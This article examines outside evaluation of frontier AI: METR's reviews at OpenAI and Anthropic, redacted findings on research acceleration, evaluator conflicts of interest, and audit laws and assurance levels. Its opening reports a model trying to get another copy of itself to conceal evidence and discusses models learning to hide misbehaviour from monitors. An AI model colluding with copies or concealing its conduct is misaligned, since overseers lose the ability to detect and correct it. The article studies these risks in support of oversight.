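METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI, the sponsor, supplied those scores.

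METR's judgement about misbehaviour has a similar weakness. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably also catch worse ones. The argument has some force, but a list of detected incidents leaves out any that nobody detected. METR says it would become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. Testing a model before its release can't settle whether misbehaviour is going undetected, and METR thinks that would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

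### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got much deeper access at Anthropic, for a different question. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied whether and how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If each model helps build the next one sooner, there is less time to check each model before it is used to build its successor. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

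Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which it would cross when AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe it had reached that point.

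METR published its findings on 5 November. The blog thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- past data on the efficiency of training methods, and on how much computing power went into each kind of training
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed which improvements
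- internal surveys on how much AI helped each team, records of code written, and spending on AI agents
- internal analyses of the same questions METR was asking
- about 15 interviews with key staff

The interviews had a scope, agreed in advance, that excluded especially sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best informed on the subject, collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR could hardly have managed without them, but their involvement means that the people under examination helped produce the evidence.

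METR's main measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index is Anthropic's own version of one that Epoch AI publishes. METR found that Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Part of that result depends on models that nobody outside can test. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Outsiders can check Anthropic's scores by rerunning benchmarks on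 the public models, but the steepest part of the curve comes from the unreleased ones.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project hold this view.

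### How solid the estimate is

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. On the simplest reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic's pace would be 1.2 without it.

The evidence METR could publish for the 80 percent figure is fairly thin. The speed-up began at about the time Anthropic's models became good enough to write code for hours without help. Researchers told METR that they could now try many more ideas, although people still directed the work. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight, as it had done with the survey in the February report, partly because a person who writes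 code faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the strongest objection that Rodriguez found. One model in the series, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times from the same scores. This is below the interval for the index but within METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3.

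METR gives further reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so progress on less tidy work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. Its speed-up looks smaller when compared with rivals' models instead of its own past. But when METR used other statistical methods, used other sets of benchmarks or left out particular models, nearly every version still gave a figure of around two. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

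METR's team had not expected a large speed-up. In this case, that is evidence against the suspicion a sceptic might have that an organisation studying catastrophic risks from AI leans towards alarming answers.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months. It found no sign of a significant one, but it isn't confident in this finding because its view changed several times as more detailed information arrived. If Anthropic had allowed three weeks instead of 11, METR might well have published a view it later dropped.

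### The August report and the threshold

Alongside this study, METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A published claim can be true and still mislead. Anthropic wrote in its public report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The public wording would also have fit a speed-up of 1.1, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic was far from its threshold or almost at it. If the uncertainty around 1.97 was similar to the interval METR gave in November, there was close to an even chance that the true speed-up had already passed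 2.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from the models was low, but questioned how Anthropic had arrived at that rating. These positions are consistent, because the pace of progress matters mostly for how dangerous the next models will be and how long anyone will have to examine them, and is little evidence of what the present ones can do.

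Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic soon said the same in a filing for its stock market launch, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. It added that it was evaluating the implications. The outside check probably hastened that admission, although Anthropic had begun its own analysis and might have reached the same view without METR.

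### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The detailed list of the data METR had seen also had to be removed, so the public has only a summary.

According to the German translation of METR's report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. METR's report includes a table of the main pieces of evidence, showing which ones it could discuss. But METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

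Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety commitments, defended the redactions on the day the report appeared. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He wrote that Anthropic had withheld exactly what was driving the speed-up because the information is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He added that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that he shares many of them.

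The road-map argument has merit, because a detailed account of which research tasks AI speeds up most would be useful to any rival, including careless ones. But the same argument could justify withholding almost any fact about how a company does research, and the company that benefits from secrecy also decides how dangerous publication would be. Anthropic was also weeks away from selling shares to the public for the first time, which gave it reasons to look fast and to avoid looking reckless. Outsiders can't tell whether either reason affected what it cut.

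The redactions also distort the debate about the findings. Ord's objection concerns the index, which is nearly the only part of the analysis that outsiders can see. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not rely mainly on the index, and METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Both points may be right. But critics can't read the stronger evidence that the defenders cite, so argument won't settle the dispute.

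Even if METR's full report stays unpublished, a second evaluator could read it and the data behind it under the same secrecy, as Krewski's team did with the Six Cities health records. This would be especially useful because METR says that much of the redacted evidence allows several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it together. Redactions could also expire, since a company's training methods will probably be much less useful to rivals two years later.

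Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, wished that Anthropic had redacted less, but accepted the cuts if the alternative was no report. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. That analysis will add detail, but it will be the company's own account of the evidence that outsiders most need to check.

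### Evaluators with employees' access

In a 12 September essay calling for slower progress, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had let in a team of six from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has company computers, office space, and about the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built.

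McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the study of acceleration, which began earlier. For two weeks in October, then, METR was working at the same company under two sets of rules. Its arrangements in 2026 compare as follows:

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could remove or block |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment of four companies, February to March | Non-public information, including answers to a questionnaire | Any non-public information |
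| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning, some incidents and test scores | Anything based on non-public information, including conclusions, through approval of the whole text |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Any non-public information, but not the overall conclusions about risk |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's risk staff see them | Listed categories only |

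The embedded team has the best terms. Researchers and evaluators had complained that the leading companies influence independent reviews too much by restricting publication and controlling access to sensitive information. The new terms partly address both complaints.

This access still falls short of what "employee-level" suggests. Access comparable to that of the risk assessment teams differs from that of the researchers who train the models, who supplied most of the evidence on acceleration. Employees also see only what the employer chooses to show them. METR's 11-week study had unusually good access for the field, but Anthropic still kept some topics out of the interviews and withheld some data from METR.

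The companies reply that giving more people access to their most valuable secrets raises the risk of a leak. METR partly agrees. Its note on the Sol evaluation calls it very reasonable for developers to review outside reports for sensitive technical details, and METR thinks companies should be able to share such details with evaluators without the details spreading further. A leak would also harm people outside the company if it helped somebody steal a dangerous model.

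Security and trade secrets justify different limits on what evaluators may see and what they may publish. Security is a good reason to vet evaluators, give them company computers and log what they open, as a company would with its own staff. It is a much weaker reason to stop a vetted evaluator from seeing a document that hundreds of employees can already read. Trade secrets are a reason to cut details from a published report but not its conclusions, because a rival learns little from reading that progress has doubled or that a safeguard failed.

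How much the new terms improve on the old ones will depend on the exception for details of how models are built. If METR's embedded team finds that a new training method is making models harder to monitor, Anthropic could treat a description of the method as one of those details and remove it, or leave in enough for readers to understand the danger. The listed categories don't settle such a case, and each side will have reason to favor its own reading. An outside referee with access to the full text could decide disputed redactions, much as a judge reads a company's documents in private before ruling on which parts are trade secrets.

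## Conflict-of-interest rules for AI evaluators, in standards and in law

A referee for disputed redactions would have to be free of ties to either side, and the evaluator who wrote the report should be free of ties to the developer. METR disclosed that one person on its study of acceleration at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses the case to show what the evaluators' own conflict-of-interest standard misses. A rule covering only payment would also have missed the job talks, because METR takes no fees from Anthropic.

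### Who pays the evaluators

Donations fund METR, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens (the units of text they bill customers for), according to METR's website. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that stopped providing them would also disrupt work unrelated to that company.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names two other small groups that Anthropic and OpenAI have turned to. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave. Most evaluators of this kind are nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money", because the field has no viable business model. Charities provide some funding, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund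 independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls their support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a pooled fund.

Other evaluators are businesses. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models. Accenture also helps companies adopt AI, so it may not want to publicise a serious fault in a product its clients use. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it audited Enron and sold it other services. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, received investment from Anthropic in 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026.

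Governments pay for their own AI institutes, so an AI company can't cut an institute's budget, but governments have interests too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, says it wants to "build trust and support confident adoption" of AI. A run of alarming test results would not help with that. Government institutes may also need the companies' cooperation, as the UK institute did when it could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

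### What the evaluators' own standard covers

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. It covers independence, access and transparency, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Some of the people who wrote the rules therefore have to follow them, as is common in young professions. Evaluators can publish a completed AEF-1 checklist with their reports.

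AEF-1 has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The more specific conditions on independence, and the gaps that Bak-Coleman finds in them, are as follows:

| Tie | What AEF-1 provides | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the evaluator | The company under test must not have organisational or financial control | No express ban on control by a competitor |
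| Competitor's shares in the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose them | Disclosure is enough, even if the stake is large |
| Jobs | A checklist question on whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |
| Family | Rules on shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly | Siblings, friends and colleagues |
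| Future access | No specific question | An evaluator may hope for another invitation |
| Donors | No specific question | A donor may own part of an AI company |

METR could truthfully answer "No" to the jobs question in the Anthropic study because the staff member was talking to Anthropic about a job but did not yet work there. METR disclosed the talks anyway, so the general rule arguably worked in this case. Bak-Coleman is still right about the checklist, because a less careful evaluator could answer "No" and not disclose such talks.

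He gives two more examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's assessment of four companies, including OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his recent job. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Both men mention their OpenAI work on their own websites, but few readers of the reports would look there.

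Scientific journals generally ask about past as well as current interests. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A few words added to one question in AEF-1 could extend it to the same period, and that question could also cover job offers.

Job offers can create large conflicts of interest because AI companies can pay evaluators far more than nonprofits can. If a company offered an evaluator earning $200,000 a year (an invented figure) four times as much, the evaluator would gain $600,000 in the first year by accepting. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a short audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Staff at a nonprofit that refuses all fees can therefore still have more money at stake than a paid auditor would receive for a whole contract.

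The job talks probably didn't soften METR's findings on Anthropic. METR criticised the company's August report, concluding that it understated how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. It is also unclear which answer would have pleased Anthropic just before its stock market launch. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to rely more than usual on the judgement of METR's team.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a broader test than the AEF-1 checklist. Staff must describe each possible conflict in full, along with what the person contributed, and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would trust the assessment materially less. This covers job offers, siblings and anything else a checklist might leave out. The test's weakness is that METR decides what a reasonable outsider would think.

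#### Competitors, donors and future invitations

Goodfire is an example of the competitor problem. If Anthropic still owns its shares in Goodfire, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could go ahead with the OpenAI assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, an evaluator partly owned by a rival might be too harsh on OpenAI, or OpenAI might suspect that its secrets could reach Anthropic.

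Banning everyone with ties to a competitor of the company under test would exclude many qualified evaluators from an already small field. Suppose each of five AI companies has recent ties to 15 percent of qualified evaluators. A rule that covers only the company under test leaves 85 percent eligible. If ties to different companies are statistically independent, a rule that covers all five leaves 44 percent (0.85⁵). The true figure would probably be higher, because the same people tend to have several ties, but the loss would still be large.

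When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can take part in the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluation team could similarly let a member with a conflict of interest run tests but not write the conclusions.

Future access is harder to deal with. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic plans three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the section of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights. That is a normal way to build trust with a new partner, but it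 means Anthropic will decide whether to expand SecureBio's access just after reading SecureBio's review of Anthropic's own report. Disclosure doesn't remove the pressure this puts on SecureBio, but granting access for a fixed term, with renewal decided by someone other than the company, would.

Donors' investments are easier to disclose, since an evaluator can ask its largest donors whether they own shares in the companies it tests. If a donor refuses to answer or holds the shares through a fund, the evaluator could report that too.

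After an earlier post by Bak-Coleman, people involved in the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1 as their answer. He responded with his list of loopholes. The Forum can reasonably defend the standard as setting only "minimum operating conditions", as its title states, and a short list of factual questions is easier to check than a broad test of independence. But a company can advertise any evaluation that meets the minimum as independent, so omissions from the list matter. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for reporting on AI audits, would address one of them by having evaluators report how the company selected them and how they were paid, as well as their conflicts of interest. Selection matters because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts told Reuters was a concern.

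### The complaint about effective altruism

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many of them think advanced AI could destroy humanity, and charities linked to the movement have funded much of the research on AI safety. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that this money makes most of the Forum's members less independent than they claim. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

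The careers he describes do overlap. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to the movement. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the same investors had paid for the inspectors.

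He expects people to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions, and that an evaluator has to look independent as well as be independent. Appearances do matter for an evaluator that asks the public to trust evidence it can't publish, but overlapping careers don't show that anybody changed a result.

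The complaint also combines two opposing pressures. An evaluator that hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to reassure people about Anthropic's models, while one that believes AI may kill everyone, or depends on donors who believe it, has a reason to warn them. An oil investor who pays for inspections probably wants a clean report, but a donor who gives money out of fear of AI may not. A donor who also owns shares in the company could want either a clean report or a critical one.

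METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's current models was low, which doesn't fit a simple bias towards alarm. Ideology is more likely to affect which questions evaluators choose than what they find. Just as Coca-Cola paid for studies of exercise, a field full of people who worry about extinction will run many tests for bioweapons and few for discrimination in hiring software, even if every result is accurate.

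Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators and company staff think too much alike. They accept that evaluators will have opinions, as long as those opinions don't settle the result in advance. One of their suggestions comes from forensic science, where laboratories test their analysts on samples with known answers. Evaluators could be tested the same way on models with known faults, which would expose both those who miss real dangers and those who report imaginary ones.

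Excluding everyone connected to effective altruism would remove many of the people who know how to run AI safety evaluations. It would be better to also fund evaluators with other interests, such as specialists in medicine, employment or disability, and let them choose their own questions.

### What the laws require

Several governments have begun to write rules for evaluators, though most of these rules do not yet require any company to be evaluated. Kalkar and colleagues survey the American measures.

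| Rule | Who must have an evaluation | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | Nobody | State Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted May 2026) | Nobody, as it sets up a voluntary pilot | State Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No designated body |
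| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Companies that sign it, for their riskiest models, with exceptions | The company itself judges whether they are qualified |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Nobody by law, but six companies have pledged to work with one | No designated body |
| Great American AI Act (federal discussion draft, June 2026) | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency |
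| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced in Congress, July 2026) | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | US Department of Commerce |

Under SB 813, an organisation can apply to become an independent verification organisation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A public register would help buyers see who is checking a product, but registration doesn't show that an auditor does good work.

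In Connecticut, a company that volunteers for verification and passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" if somebody sues it. That gives companies a reason to take part, but also to look for the most lenient of the five evaluators. The state could prevent this by assigning the evaluator or making companies report earlier rejections.

Illinois has the strongest of the enacted American rules. It requires audits that cover catastrophic risks, by auditors who are competent and "financially independent" of the frontier companies. If that phrase means that the auditor can take no money from the company, somebody else will have to pay. If it has its usual accounting meaning, the company can pay the fee, but the auditor can't own shares in it or depend on it for too much income. Which meaning applies will probably affect the auditors more than anything else in the law, and Illinois has until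 2028 to clarify this.

Apart from the phrase in the Illinois law, Kalkar and colleagues' survey mentions no provision in the American measures that stops a company from choosing or paying its evaluator. It also mentions no duty to publish the results. Without such a duty, a company could advertise a good evaluation and withhold a bad one, as drug makers did with unfavourable trials before registration.

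#### Europe

Companies can choose to follow the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code requires independent outside evaluation of the models that pose the greatest risks, but a company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception matters while qualified evaluators are scarce. The company reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary if this is needed to deal with the risks.

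The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, so the company neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. The Act lets the Commission demand access through ordinary software interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. A draft rule would specify that this covers the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the systems it runs on, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, welcomes the change partly because it would reduce legal battles over access. On paper, these powers go further than METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which excludes model architecture and customer data.

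#### Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. They promised to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The promises are voluntary. CNBC reports open questions about who will fund the evaluators, how much they will see and whom they will report to.

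Evaluators also depend on company employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff.

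The two federal proposals would make evaluation compulsory every six months and put a federal agency in charge of licensing evaluators. The Great American AI Act would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small nonprofit might not dare to evaluate a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the draft would protect careless evaluators as well as those who make reasonable mistakes, so the agency would have to rely mainly on its power to withdraw licences to keep evaluators careful. The draft would also override some state laws on AI, possibly including the stricter ones.

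Companies are trying to shape these rules. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The government would not act on serious faults that fell well below that level.

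Polls show public support for outside checks, but poll sponsors can also have an interest in the result. In a poll from Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification organisations, 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of them. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent wanted compulsory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed down. Quinnipiac has less at stake, but it asked about standards in general, not verification organisations.

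### How thorough an audit should be

An audit required by law can be anything from a few weeks of testing one model to years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through a software interface, plus a few internal documents | Differences between the documents and what staff really do, and systems nobody mentioned |
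| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Several systems in more depth, internal records, and interviews across the company | Faults outside the samples, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Deception sophisticated enough to defeat the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of facilities | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

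An AAL-1 auditor might report after three weeks that it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had trained no large models in secret, because the auditor would have tracked the company's computing power. AAL-4 is meant for very high stakes, such as verifying that the United States and China both meet shared basic standards of AI safety and security.

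The levels are useful because an accurate audit of one product can give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues list several ways this can happen. The auditor may examine the well-controlled public model while the company uses a riskier one internally. The company may later give the audited model a new tool or loosen a filter. It may also protect its public website well but its model weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

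METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol resembles an AAL-1 audit. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were closer to AAL-2 in length and access, but covered a single question and relied on two Anthropic researchers to collect data. The embedded team may eventually go further, but would still fall short of AAL-3, which requires full access to every model and the authority to examine any part of the company. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

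The rules on independence also become stricter at each level. An AAL-1 auditor only has to make the usual disclosures. At AAL-2, the auditor must also have several sources of income and disclose its terms of engagement, and people must wait before moving between the auditor and the company. The money has to come from someone other than the company only at AAL-3 and above.

That order is practical because nobody has yet set up a fund to pay auditors, but the risk of bias is a reason to reverse it. An AAL-1 auditor takes much of what the company says on trust and has few records to check it against, so a friendly auditor has the most room to be lenient at that level. METR's donations already satisfy the AAL-3 payment rule, which shows that less thorough audits can meet it too.

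Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so its recommendations would bring those organisations more work. Still, the costs are small for the companies being audited. Two AAL-2 audits a year at five companies, roughly what the FRONTIER AI Act might require, would cost about $10 million at the low end of the estimate.

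The frequency of audits may matter as much as their depth. If a company releases a major model every two months, a yearly audit of the latest model would miss five out of six. An Illinois auditor would therefore learn more by examining how the company decides whether any model is safe to release, then checking those decisions against the records of the models released since the last visit. Brundage and colleagues propose adding reviews after major releases or serious incidents, with automatic monitoring in between, and letting an audit's conclusions lapse once the conditions behind them no longer hold.
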